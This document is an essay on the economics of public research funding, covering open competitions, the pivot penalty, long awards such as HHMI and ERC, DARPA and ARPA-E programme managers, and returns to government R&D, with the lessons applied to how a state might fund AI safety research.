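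The open competitions also attracted different firms, which were more likely to be in places such as Silicon Valley. Of their applicants, 9.7 per cent already had venture capital, compared with 2.3 per cent of applicants to the competitions with set topics. Better applicants would not by themselves produce a jump at the line between winners and losers, because the losers in the same competition were better too. But an award might do more for a start-up than for an established contractor. If so, a funder could get the same benefit by recruiting start-ups and still telling them what to build.

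Howell and colleagues checked in several ways whether openness itself explained the results. Controlling for firms' age, size and technology hardly changed the results, and young or small firms did not account for them. Among 507 firms that had first applied for a named technology and later entered an open competition, an open award raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points. Its effect on venture capital was no longer clear after adjusting for differences between firms. Among the named topics, awards in looser ones, where proposals differed more from one another, led to more patents and more citations to those patents. This comparison helps separate openness from other features of the open competitions, such as asking firms to find an interested customer within the Air Force. In the worst case the researchers considered, hidden differences between firms would explain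 about half of the gap in contracts and investment. Openness itself therefore probably explains much of the gain in contracts and patents, while the gain in investment seems to depend more on who applies.

Congress has since required every part of the Defense Department with such a programme to hold open competitions. The lesson for safety research is narrower, because the Air Force had been choosing the approach and often the exact product. The study is evidence against directing research that closely, but it is weak evidence about a state that chooses only the problem. An earlier study by Howell found large benefits from similar awards by the US Department of Energy, which did name topics, but broad ones such as hardware and software for solar power.

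Fully open calls would also suit safety research less well than they suited the Air Force. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* attributes the success of the open competitions largely to firms adapting technology they were already developing for civilian customers. Given the same freedom, AI firms would mostly offer tools that make models more reliable, which need public money least. They would seldom offer evidence that a product should be delayed. A call could instead name the problem and let applicants choose the approach.

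### When companies replace the state

If a state stops paying for research on a subject, companies may fund the researchers instead and choose the topics. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) linked the grants of researchers at 22 American universities to their patents, papers and careers. They studied what happened when federal funding for a researcher's narrow field fell sharply for reasons largely unrelated to the researcher. Affected researchers made up part of the loss with private money. They published less and were less likely to start high-tech companies, but they patented more. The lost papers tended to be the better and more basic ones. The extra patents were cited less than usual and more often belonged to private firms.

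The researchers also had less money overall, so the change of funder cannot explain the whole effect. The study is also about cuts, and new spending may not have the opposite effect. Still, it suggests that additionality should cover more than whether a project would go ahead without the state. A university group might study the same AI model with a company's money, but the company could then own the results or delay their publication. That would matter most for tests of the company's own products, and it gives a state a reason to fund the work even when a company offers to.

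### How well people do after they move

A funder that persuades researchers to change direction also needs them to do good work in the new area. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined this in millions of papers and patents. It measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same person's earlier papers. The scale runs from 0, for someone who cites the same journals in the same proportions, to 1, for someone who cites none of them. A researcher who had always cited two journals equally and now cites one of them and a new one equally would score 0.5.

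Papers were less influential the further their authors had moved from their earlier work. Of the papers closest to that work, 7.4 per cent were among the most-cited 5 per cent for their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of those furthest from it. The pattern held across fields, career stages and types of funding, and the penalty has grown over the past five decades. The physicists who helped found molecular biology in the mid-twentieth century may therefore be a poor guide to how physicists would do in a new field today.

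Scientists may change field because their work is going badly, and that could explain their lower impact after the move. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that forced or tempted people to move. After a journal retracted a paper, scientists who had been building on it had to find other work, and their later papers lost impact as they moved away from their earlier research. Covid-19 drew researchers from many fields into one subject within months. Papers on the disease received unusually many citations, but papers by researchers whose earlier work was further from the subject still did worse than papers by those who had worked closer to it.

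Citation counts could exaggerate the penalty, because a newcomer has fewer friends in the field to cite her and readers may take longer to find a paper that joins two subjects. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review of an earlier version, raised the timing of rewards and changing preferences at journals as other possible explanations. The evaluator also thought the study should have explored the benefits of moving more fully, and would have preferred to measure distance by field, which matters here because a mathematician who starts to cite machine-learning journals may still be doing the same kind of mathematics.

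### Inviting outsiders into alignment

Public calls that invite mathematicians, economists and others into alignment research, as AISI's fund does, require some of them to move far from their previous work. Together, the findings of Myers and of Hill and colleagues suggest that few researchers will move from distant fields for grants of ordinary size, that their early work will on average have less impact than work in their old field would have had, and that many will return to that field when the funding ends. A one-year grant is a bad fit because it would cover the months in which a newcomer learns the subject and end just as she became useful.

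Some good evidence supports the usual reply that outsiders bring ideas that insiders lack. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted online with a reward for a solution. People whose field was further from the problem were more likely to send in a winning answer. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that when a leading life scientist died early, newcomers entered the subject and wrote an unusually large share of its most-cited papers. But Myers notes that these newcomers came from neighbouring fields, so they had moved a moderate distance.

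These results are compatible with the pivot penalty because the two measure different things. Hill and colleagues averaged over everyone who moved, whereas a contest counts only the best answer, and the sponsor spends almost nothing on outsiders who look at the problem and have nothing to offer. An average can also mislead a funder that needs only one approach to work. Suppose that 20 insiders all pursue one idea, which has a 10 per cent chance of being right. If the funder replaces five of them with outsiders who each pursue an unrelated idea with a 3 per cent chance, the chance that at least one idea works rises from 10 to 23 per cent. The gain disappears if the outsiders adopt the insiders' idea, which may happen if they are trained too thoroughly in the existing field. The gain also depends on someone recognising the right answer, which was easier for the companies that posted problems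 than it would be for a funder of alignment research.

A funder can write its call so that researchers from other fields have less to learn before they can contribute. A specialist in formal verification can use what she already knows to try to prove that an AI-controlled machine stays within safe limits, but she would have to start again if the call asked for experiments on chatbots. Economists have long studied how to get honest work out of someone who knows more than the person paying, and a funder could ask them to study that problem with an AI system as the worker. To write such calls, the funder needs alignment researchers who know the other discipline well enough to state the problem in its terms without losing the part that matters for safety. If nobody can do that yet, the funder could pay outsiders to spend a few months with an alignment group before asking them for a proposal,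 then offer several years of support to those who come back with an idea.

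## Comparisons of project grants, long personal awards and programme managers

Offering newcomers several years of support makes sense only if long awards lead researchers to do different work than short grants would. Economists have tested this by comparing the papers of scientists on long awards, block funding and ordinary project grants. There is also some evidence on programme managers, because since 2009 the United States has had an energy research agency that uses them, alongside older funders of similar work.

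### The Howard Hughes comparison

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation, gives long personal awards to biomedical scientists, whom it calls investigators. They stay at their universities and can change subject without HHMI's permission. In the 1990s an appointment lasted five years, and HHMI usually renewed it at least once. Investigators who lost their appointments kept some of their funding for two more years. A project grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically lasted three to five years, paid for a specified piece of work and was hard to renew without good results. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) used this contrast to test Manso's theory that people try new methods if their funder tolerates early failure and rewards later success.

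HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing well, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would not show the effect of the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won competitive prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's earlier record, including publications and grants, to estimate the chance of an HHMI appointment, and gave more weight to prize-winners who closely resembled the investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed. For example, if investigators went from two highly cited papers a year to four, while similar prize-winners went from two to three, the estimated effect of the appointment would be one more highly cited paper a year.

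The appointment raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. Investigators also published 35 per cent more flops, defined as papers that drew fewer citations, allowing for their age, than the same scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. They also moved into new topics. The keywords on their papers were newer than those of the comparison group and changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

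HHMI may have picked scientists who were already about to succeed. Its judges could learn about experiments still under way, but the matching used only what was already on record, so it could not distinguish a scientist with an unpublished breakthrough from one without. Azoulay and colleagues answer that the weighted groups had followed similar paths until the appointments. They add that if HHMI had picked rising stars, its investigators should have had fewer flops afterwards, but they had more.

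Flops increased by about as much as total output, so each paper was roughly as likely to flop as it would have been with NIH funding. A laboratory that did more of everything would show the same pattern, so the extra flops are weaker evidence than they seem that investigators worked differently. The change in topics is better evidence, because neither talent nor a bigger laboratory obviously leads a scientist to leave her old subject.

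HHMI also gave its investigators more money than a typical NIH grant, and they could hold NIH grants at the same time. The study therefore measures the combined effect of money, time, freedom and prestige, and cannot show how much each contributed. Its subjects were a small elite with years of published work. AI safety has few such people, so a funder that copied HHMI would have to give the same freedom to researchers with much less published work to judge them by.

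### Who gains from competition in Japan

Block funding gives some freedom to everyone an institution employs, whatever their record. Japan is a good place to compare it with competitive grants because the same professors use both. In its national universities, a full professor and one or two junior colleagues traditionally formed a unit that received a research allowance of roughly $15,000 to $35,000 a year. Members of the unit could also apply for peer-reviewed national grants. Wang, Lee and Walsh, in *Funding model and creativity in science* (2018), surveyed scientists about papers they had published between 2001 and 2006 and asked who had paid for the project behind each one. This is more reliable than reading the acknowledgements, where scientists often list grants that had nothing to do with the work and leave out block funding.

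The analysis covered 1,399 professors. On average, 41 per cent of a project's money came from the institution and 33 per cent from the main national grant scheme. Wang and colleagues called a project competitive if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution, and about three-quarters of projects met that definition.

They judged a paper's novelty by whether it cited journals that other papers rarely cite together. For two journals, i and j, in a given year, they calculated

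commonness = N(i,j) × N / (N(i) × N(j)),

where N(i,j) is the number of times the pair occurs in the reference lists of all papers, N(i) and N(j) are the numbers of pairs that include each journal, and N is the number of all pairs. Suppose that there are a million pairs and each journal is in 1 per cent of them. Chance alone would put the two together 100 times. If they occur together only 20 times, their commonness is 0.2. Each paper's score came from the pair a tenth of the way up its list, starting with the rarest, so that one odd reference could not make a conventional paper look novel.

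Wang and colleagues estimate that competitive projects scored about 30 per cent lower on commonness, on average, than similar block-funded ones, although they had expected competition to produce more conventional work. But the benefit went to established researchers. Competitive projects scored about 45 per cent lower than block-funded ones among associate and full professors, and about 40 per cent higher among assistant professors. They scored a third lower among men and about 70 per cent higher among women. Researchers outside the seven most prestigious universities also seemed to benefit less than those at them, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

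The contrast between junior and senior researchers is the most reliable of these results. The difference between women and men is less reliable, because only about 5 per cent of the respondents were women and the difference was no longer statistically clear under narrower definitions of competitive funding. The study also began with published papers, so it missed projects that produced none. If bold block-funded projects failed more often, this would make competitive funding look better than it was. This bias could explain the average result, but not why the pattern reversed for junior researchers.

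Panels may reject bold ideas from junior applicants, or junior applicants may not submit them. Wang and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals, so they could not tell which. A grant may also restrict what junior researchers do after they receive it. To check this, Wang and colleagues separated projects that had gone largely to plan from those that had changed. Juniors were at a disadvantage under competitive funding in both groups, but the disadvantage was more than twice as large in projects that had changed. Perhaps juniors felt bound to deliver what they had promised, while seniors felt free to follow a surprising result. But Wang and colleagues describe some of their assumptions as "perhaps heroic", and projects that change course may also differ from the rest in other ways.

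A safety funder that relies entirely on open competition may therefore get its boldest proposals from people with secure jobs. Block funding would reach researchers without that security, but some of it would go to people with no new ideas. A possible compromise is to award fellowships to junior researchers themselves, without tying the money to a project. Someone still has to choose the fellows, but they can change their plans without asking the head of a laboratory.

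### Long awards chosen by a panel

The European Research Council (ERC) awards long grants by competition. The European Union set it up in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. Its grants last up to five years and average about €2 million, and applicants choose their own topic and team. The ERC tells its reviewers not to avoid risk. Between 2007 and 2013 it received about 43,000 applications and funded about 4,400.

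Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, compared applicants' publications before and after they applied. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Such papers are more likely to become highly cited, but their success varies more. They also take longer to gain citations and attract few from their own field, so they can look weak to specialist panels that rely on recent citation counts.

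Applicants with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win a grant. This was true even among applicants who had written a paper in the most-cited 1 per cent of their field. This penalty was larger for early-career researchers. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), adds that it was also larger for applicants outside the top institutions. These results are consistent with those from Japan, and they come from a funder that had asked its panels to take risks. But the study measured novelty from applicants' past papers, not their proposals, and a scientist with a record of novel work can submit a cautious or badly planned proposal.

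Veugelers and colleagues also examined whether winning a grant led scientists to do riskier work. For established scientists, it did not clearly do so. Early-career winners did more risky work than applicants rejected at the second stage, but part of this difference arose because the rejected applicants became more cautious. If, for example, novel papers rose from 20 to 21 per cent of the winners' output and fell from 20 to 16 per cent of the rejected applicants', the estimated effect would be five percentage points, although the winners' share rose by only one. The rejected applicants may have learned that panels don't reward novelty and chosen safer work before applying again. If so, the competition discouraged risky work, and the ERC could not have seen this by looking only at the people it funded.

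HHMI's awards seem to have changed the work of established scientists, while the ERC's did not, even though both were long and generous. The studies used different measures, so the contrast may not be real. If it is, one possible reason is that an ERC grant supports a project the scientist has proposed, while an HHMI appointment supports the scientist and can be renewed. Adding two years to an ordinary grant may therefore not be enough to get safety researchers to explore.

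Other special schemes for unusual research have had similar trouble. Veugelers and colleagues describe a French and a Swiss scheme in which scientists with records of novel research were more likely to apply. They were no more likely than others to win funding in France, and less likely in Switzerland. An NSF scheme let officials fund risky projects without outside review. The officials routinely spent only a small percentage of the money available, even though some of the projects they funded had transformative results. Officials who can take risks may not do so if a failure would embarrass them and a success would do little for their careers.

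### How a programme manager works

At DARPA, taking such risks is the official's main job. *ARPA* (Fuchs, 2019) contrasts DARPA, which gives power to its programme staff, with HHMI, which gives freedom to the investigator. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) identifies two main features of the DARPA model: a flexible administration, and managers with wide authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them closely. ARPA-E, the US energy agency, copied both.

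The agency first hires a specialist from a university, a company or another laboratory for a fixed term, usually three to five years. Suppose she thinks current methods for catching sabotage by AI systems are too slow and expensive to use widely. She spends her first months visiting laboratories and holding workshops to find out what is blocking progress. She may learn that several groups have promising monitors but no common set of sabotage attempts to test them on.

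Next she has to persuade the agency's director that the problem deserves a programme. DARPA managers prepare for this with a list of questions named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s. They have to explain without jargon what they want to do, how people do it today, what is new in their approach and who would care if it worked. They also have to state the risks, the cost and the tests that would show success halfway through and at the end. For the monitors, the final test might be to catch 99 per cent of sabotage attempts the developers have never seen, with fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 tasks.

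Once the director agrees, the manager publishes a call for proposals. At ARPA-E, applicants first send a short concept paper, and the agency encourages the more promising ones to write a full proposal. Outside experts score the proposals, and applicants can reply to their comments before the agency decides. The manager treats the scores as advice and can recommend a proposal with mediocre scores because it covers an approach that the others neglect. The agency's leaders then approve or reject the manager's recommendations.

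She then agrees milestones with each team. She visits the laboratories, checks progress every few months and introduces teams that could help one another. If one monitor fails its test, she can change the plan, or end the project and give the money to a better one. She also looks for someone to use the results, often a branch of the armed forces at DARPA and a company or an investor at ARPA-E. When her term ends she leaves, and her successor can start something else.

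The fixed term helps with the problem Cohen and Noll found in large technology programmes, because a manager who is leaving anyway has less reason to protect a failing project. But a good idea that needs ten years may lose the manager defending it after three.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the model suits only research that serves a mission, involves a technology at an early stage of improvement and falls in an area where existing institutions are doing a poor job of developing new ideas. Research on monitoring AI systems meets these conditions fairly well. Eliciting latent knowledge is a harder case because, as with pilots, early results would give a manager little basis for stopping a project.

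### Evidence from ARPA-E

Most of the evidence about DARPA comes from case histories. ARPA-E is easier to study statistically because researchers have used its records of proposals and scores, and because other parts of the US Department of Energy fund similar research.

Goldstein and Kearney (2017), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared reviewers' scores with the choices of ARPA-E's managers. The managers preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer thought highly of the idea, and did not simply take those with the best average scores. For example, a proposal with scores of 3, 3 and 3 out of 5 has the same average as one with 5, 3 and 1, but a manager would be more likely to choose the second.

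The managers' choices have much the same effect as NSF's golden tickets. They also show that officials will use their discretion to take risks in an agency designed for that, whereas NSF officials left most of their discretionary money unspent. But the finding doesn't show whether the managers chose well, because nobody knows what the rejected teams would have done with the money.

*Simultaneous pursuit of discovery and invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2018) traced the papers and patents from nearly 4,000 awards that the department made between 2009 and 2015, mostly to companies and universities. The department normally separates basic from applied research, while its agency ARPA-E funds projects that combine them. ARPA-E's awards had at least five times the odds of producing both a paper and a patent, compared with similar awards from elsewhere in the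 department. If 2 per cent of other awards produced both, for example, five times the odds would mean about 9 per cent of ARPA-E's did. ARPA-E's awards produced more patents without producing fewer papers.

The result is good evidence that research aimed at a practical goal need not produce less science. It is weaker evidence that the same team does better work under a programme manager than on a grant. The managers may have chosen projects that were likely to lead to both papers and patents under any funder, and ARPA-E's interest in commercial use gave the teams more reason to file patents.

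*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. The funded start-ups patented more than both rejected applicants and other clean-technology start-ups. They did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not clearly better than the other start-ups. Since the rejected applicants may have been weaker companies to begin with, the comparison with them probably overstates the benefit of ARPA-E funding.

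A safety funder with programme managers would depend heavily on a few people's judgement. When researchers disagree about which approaches could work, a manager can back a promising minority view that a panel would reject, but she can also spend the whole budget on a mistaken theory. Several managers with different views and separate budgets would reduce this risk, though a small field may not have enough good candidates. Many of the best-informed candidates would come from AI companies and might want to return to them, which would give them the same conflict of interest as company reviewers.

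None of these studies compares a programme manager with a long personal award for work on the same problem, so the choice between them has to depend on what the funder knows. A manager is more useful when she can say what progress would look like within a year or two, because she can then move money from failing projects to promising ones. When nobody can say that, a long award to a capable researcher is better, since a manager supervising closely would mostly reward whatever is easiest to report.

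| What was compared | Outcome | Effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI investigators and similar scientists on NIH grants | Highly cited papers, flops and topics | 96% more papers in the top 1%, 35% more flops, newer topics | HHMI may have picked people about to succeed, and it gave them more money |
| Competitive and block-funded projects in Japan | Novelty of the papers | Higher on average, but apparently lower for junior researchers and women | The sample left out projects without papers and included few women |
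| ERC applicants with and without highly novel records | Chance of winning a grant | Lower for those with novel records, especially early in their careers | Past papers may not reflect the quality or novelty of the proposal |
| ERC winners and losers | Novelty of later papers | No clear gain for established scientists; some for early-career winners | Part of the gain arose because losers became more cautious |
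| ARPA-E managers' choices and reviewers' scores | Which proposals won funding | Managers favoured proposals that divided reviewers | Nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have done |
| ARPA-E and other Department of Energy awards | Both a paper and a patent | At least five times the odds | Managers may have chosen projects likely to produce both anyway |
| ARPA-E start-ups and other clean-technology start-ups | Patents and business success | More patents, no clear commercial advantage | Only 25 funded companies |

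## Estimates of what public research money yields

Comparisons of long awards, project grants and programme managers show which way of spending research money works better, but not how much research would have happened without the money. Economists have tried to estimate this for individual applicants, fields of medicine, wartime and space research, and the whole American economy. Their estimates range from one extra paper per grant to returns of over 100 per cent a year, partly because the studies measure different outcomes.

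### What happens to applicants who lose

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, used all applications for the NIH's standard research grants between 1980 and 2000 to compare applicants just above and just below the funding line. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent over the about 14 papers published by applicants who narrowly lost.

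Jacob and Lefgren suggest that scientists whose NIH grant applications are rejected find money elsewhere. Each grant paid for far more than one paper, but most of those papers would have appeared anyway with other funding, so the grants added little to these applicants' output.

Public grants may add more to science as a whole than a comparison of funded and unfunded teams suggests. Suppose a state funds team A, team B narrowly misses, and a foundation then pays for B. Both projects go ahead, so comparing the two teams suggests that the state's money achieved nothing. But if the state had stayed out, both teams would have applied to the foundation. If the foundation could afford only one of them, the state's money added a project. If it had more money than good proposals, it would have funded both, and the state's grant only saved it the cost of one.

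How much public funding adds to AI safety research therefore depends on whether money or good projects are scarcer. Coefficient Giving's rapid growth makes it more likely that a strong proposal would find a private backer, though it does not guarantee one. AISI asks applicants to argue that their research would not happen otherwise, but they can hardly know what a foundation would have decided. AISI could learn more by going back to the applicants it narrowly rejected after a year and asking whether their projects went ahead and who paid for them.

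### From grants to patents and medicines

Comparing applicants also leaves out everyone else who uses their results. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) traced NIH grants to the company patents that built on them. It relied on the same quirk of NIH organisation as Myers, which gave some areas of research extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An additional $10 million in NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents.

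The word "net" matters because companies might have cut their own research when the state did more. In *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, a review of the study, Ouellette (2018) stresses that the study found no measurable displacement of this kind. She is less sure what the patents are worth. The benefit to society could be larger than estimated if patients gain more than the companies do, or if companies use research without citing it. It could be smaller if patents cite papers that didn't really influence the invention.

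Azoulay and three colleagues later asked which medicines depend on research that a smaller NIH would not have funded. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, they used the NIH's priority rankings to identify the lowest-ranked 40 per cent of projects it funded between 1980 and 2007. Of the 557 small-molecule drugs that American regulators approved between 2000 and 2023, 51.4 per cent had a patent citing at least one study from those projects. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut* lists the leukaemia drug Gleevec and the HIV drug Truvada among these drugs.

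A 40 per cent cut would not necessarily have prevented half of the drugs. A patent may cite a paper that the inventors could have done without, and a patent that cites many papers is likely to include one from a low-ranked project. If low-ranked projects produced 40 per cent of NIH papers, for example, a patent citing four NIH papers at random would have an 87 per cent chance of citing at least one of theirs. The actual proportion among drugs with any NIH citation is also 87 per cent. Under a stricter test, where at least a quarter of a drug's citations must be to low-ranked research, the share falls to 11.7 per cent. Both figures leave out research that influenced a drug only through later studies, so the true dependence could be greater than the stricter test suggests.

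In the same study, 40 drugs had patents directly linked to an NIH grant, and Clancy reports in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that 14 of them acknowledged a low-ranked grant. That is 35 per cent, close to the 40 per cent expected if the rankings did not predict which grants would lead to a drug. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result fits the evidence that review scores barely distinguish between good proposals. The lowest-ranked grants the NIH funded may therefore have been worth nearly as much as the average one.

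### Research for war and for the Moon

Most studies of public research money examine small changes to an existing budget. Starting a state programme in a young field is a much larger change, and the closest precedents are research missions. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush ran during the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945, the OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government was paying for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

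Gross and Sampat divided American invention into clusters, each covering one technology in one county. They compared clusters where the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had paid for a large share of the 1940s patents with clusters where it had paid for none. Patenting trends in the two groups had been similar before the war. By 1970 the clusters with the most OSRD research were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war and fell afterwards, but by 1960 they were ten times the pre-war level.

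The wartime contractors' later patents do not explain this growth, and it did not depend on further federal money. New companies started in these places and others moved in. These moves make the national gain hard to measure, because a company that leaves Ohio for Massachusetts adds patents to one county and takes them from another. Gross and Sampat reply that American patenting in OSRD's technologies also grew faster than foreign patenting after the war. This comparison supports a national gain, although the war had also wrecked industry in several of the other countries, which may explain part of the gap.

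OSRD permanently shifted American patents towards electronics and communications, so a mission can redirect inventors for decades if it is big enough. By contrast, Myers found that the effect of a single NIH grant on its winner's topics faded within five years. But in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against generalising too freely from the war. Bush's contractors had an urgent goal that few people disputed, and armed forces waiting to use whatever worked.

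The race to the Moon also had an agreed goal. The budget of NASA, the American space agency, rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966 (in 2021 prices), or 4.4 per cent of federal spending. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tested whether this money made American manufacturing grow. NASA had looked for the companies with the most promising technology, and those companies might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley ignored NASA's choices and used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that spaceflight required. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to find which industries in which counties had a head start, and followed those industries until 1992.

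NASA spending made the favoured industries larger. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said their employment and output grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to others. But other industries in the same county did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties, and the companies that grew did not become much more productive. Each dollar of NASA spending raised output by about $0.30. The usual figure for government spending in general is $0.60 to $0.80, according to Florida State University (2026).

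The $0.30 estimate is uncertain, since Kantor and Whalley (2023) had put the figure at $1.60 in an earlier version of the paper with much the same design. Neither version found that the technology spread to other firms. Kantor's explanation is that NASA's engineers quickly combined existing ideas and added little new knowledge. Whalley concludes that people should judge a mission by how much they value reaching its goal, and not expect a general boost to the economy as well.

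The OSRD and NASA results are hard to compare directly, because patents can increase without making companies more productive. The NASA study covers only manufacturing, and excludes what NASA spent at universities and in its own research centres. Comparisons between counties also miss any benefit that reaches all of them equally, such as better weather forecasts from satellites.

### Returns across the whole economy

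Studies of national productivity can include such benefits. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examines the major changes that Congress made after the Second World War to the research budgets of five federal agencies, including NASA, the NIH and the Defense Department. It focuses on changes that were largely unexpected and were not responses to the state of the economy. It tracks productivity, meaning output relative to the labour and capital that businesses use, for up to 15 years after each change.

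Gains from civilian research became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Some of those gains came from schools, roads and other public works that state and local governments built over the same period. After allowing for these public works, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that civilian government research earned an average return of 140 to 210 per cent a year and accounted for at least a fifth of productivity growth since the Second World War.

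A rough calculation shows where such a high return comes from. Economists treat past research spending as a stock of knowledge that gradually loses value. The American government's civilian stock has averaged 3.9 per cent of annual national output, so enlarging it by 1 per cent costs 0.039 per cent of output. According to the estimates, this eventually raises annual output by about 0.06 per cent. That gain is roughly one and a half times the cost, and it recurs every year until the knowledge goes out of date.

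Other work reaches similar conclusions. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* discusses a 2024 study by Arnaud Dyèvre alongside that of Fieldhouse and Mertens, and values both for looking beyond single programmes, which may not represent government research as a whole. Dyèvre used data on individual companies and their patents, and attributed about a third of the post-war slowdown in American productivity growth to the decline in government research. Fieldhouse and Mertens report in *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2026) that their estimates are broadly in line with earlier ones for private research. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) is more cautious, and finds little consensus on how large the benefits are or how to measure spillovers.

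More than half of the additional civilian money in Fieldhouse and Mertens's study went to space research at NASA, whose contracts produced no detectable spillovers in Kantor and Whalley's study. Both findings could be right if the benefits came from NASA's work with universities or spread evenly across the country. But a national study relies on a limited number of large budget changes, so if something else raised productivity in the years after NASA's expansion, the estimated return to research could include that gain. Until somebody reconciles the two studies, the estimate of 140 to 210 per cent is better evidence that returns are high than of their size.

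Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that military research raised productivity within 15 years, and their estimates of its return were too imprecise to support a conclusion. The armed forces keep much of their research secret and spend more on developing products than on basic knowledge. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. OSRD's contracts were military too, but many of the technologies they produced, such as mass-produced penicillin, soon had civilian uses. Secrecy is a likely reason for the difference, and it also affects AI safety research. A government laboratory that tests whether models can help people make weapons has to keep some of its results private, so other researchers will learn less from it than from an openly published proof or monitoring method.

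### When the money goes into pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that a sudden increase in government research spending partly bids up the pay of existing scientists, because most research spending goes on pay and a country cannot train many more scientists within a year or two. Using American survey data on earnings, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves could be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

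Suppose all research spending goes on salaries. If spending rises by 10 per cent and salaries rise by 3 per cent, the money buys only 6.8 per cent more of researchers' time. Anyone who assumes 10 per cent more research overstates the increase by nearly half. Companies that receive no public money also have to pay the higher salaries, so they may do less research of their own.

Some research money may only raise salaries, which is a strong reason not to treat a bigger budget as proof of more research. But this does little to undermine the returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens report. They related dollars of public money to later productivity, so any dollar that only raised a salary has already lowered their estimate. They also found that increases in civilian research money led to more doctorates in science and engineering and more working researchers. Over a decade or so, then, the supply of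 scientists grows, and a smaller share of the money goes to higher pay for the same people.

AI safety is closer to Goolsbee's short run. Few people understand advanced models well enough to test them, and the companies that build those models want to hire them too. A university or ministry with fixed pay scales may leave posts unfilled rather than raise salaries. If it fills them, the gain depends on where the recruits come from. Suppose a government creates 50 research posts. If all 50 recruits previously worked on making models more powerful, safety research gains 50 people. If 40 of them come from companies' safety teams and foundation-funded laboratories that cannot replace them, the field gains ten.

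The 40 transfers could still be worthwhile, because a researcher outside a company can publish a finding that would delay the company's product. But the state would be spending most of its money on researchers' independence, and should not count the 50 posts as 50 more safety researchers.

A state can limit the wage effect by recruiting from professions where AI companies compete less for staff, though the pivot penalty then applies. It can also pay for doctorates and training fellowships, which increase the number of researchers, but only after some years. Computing time does not raise salaries directly, and it helps researchers who have ideas they cannot afford to test. The extra money should grow no faster than the number of people able to use it, which favors a budget that rises over several years over a large sum that officials must spend quickly.

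### The next pound for safety

The high average returns are for American civilian research since the 1940s, most of it in large fields with trained people and more good proposals than money, so a finance minister cannot infer from them what another pound for AI safety research would bring. The next pound might bring more than average in a small, neglected field, because the easiest useful work is still undone, or less if the best researchers already have funding and the money goes to weaker ideas or higher pay. The NIH evidence on low-ranked grants gives some reason to doubt that returns fall steeply, but the NIH was choosing from thousands of proposals in established sciences.

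Productivity is also the wrong measure for much of this work. Research that makes models reliable may raise output, but a test that leads a company to withdraw a dangerous model lowers it at first. If the disaster the test averts would not have happened that year, only the loss appears in that year's statistics. Safety research that also makes models more capable would appear as a gain, even if the more powerful system made an accident more likely.

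Medicine has the data a funder needs to make better estimates. In *Taking Stock*, Sampat calls biomedical research perhaps the best setting for studying science funding, because researchers can link grants to papers, papers to patents and patents to drugs, and then estimate what the drugs are worth. For example, doctors know how many people have leukaemia and how long they live with and without treatment. AI safety lacks the last links, because nobody can count the disasters averted and averting them has no market price.

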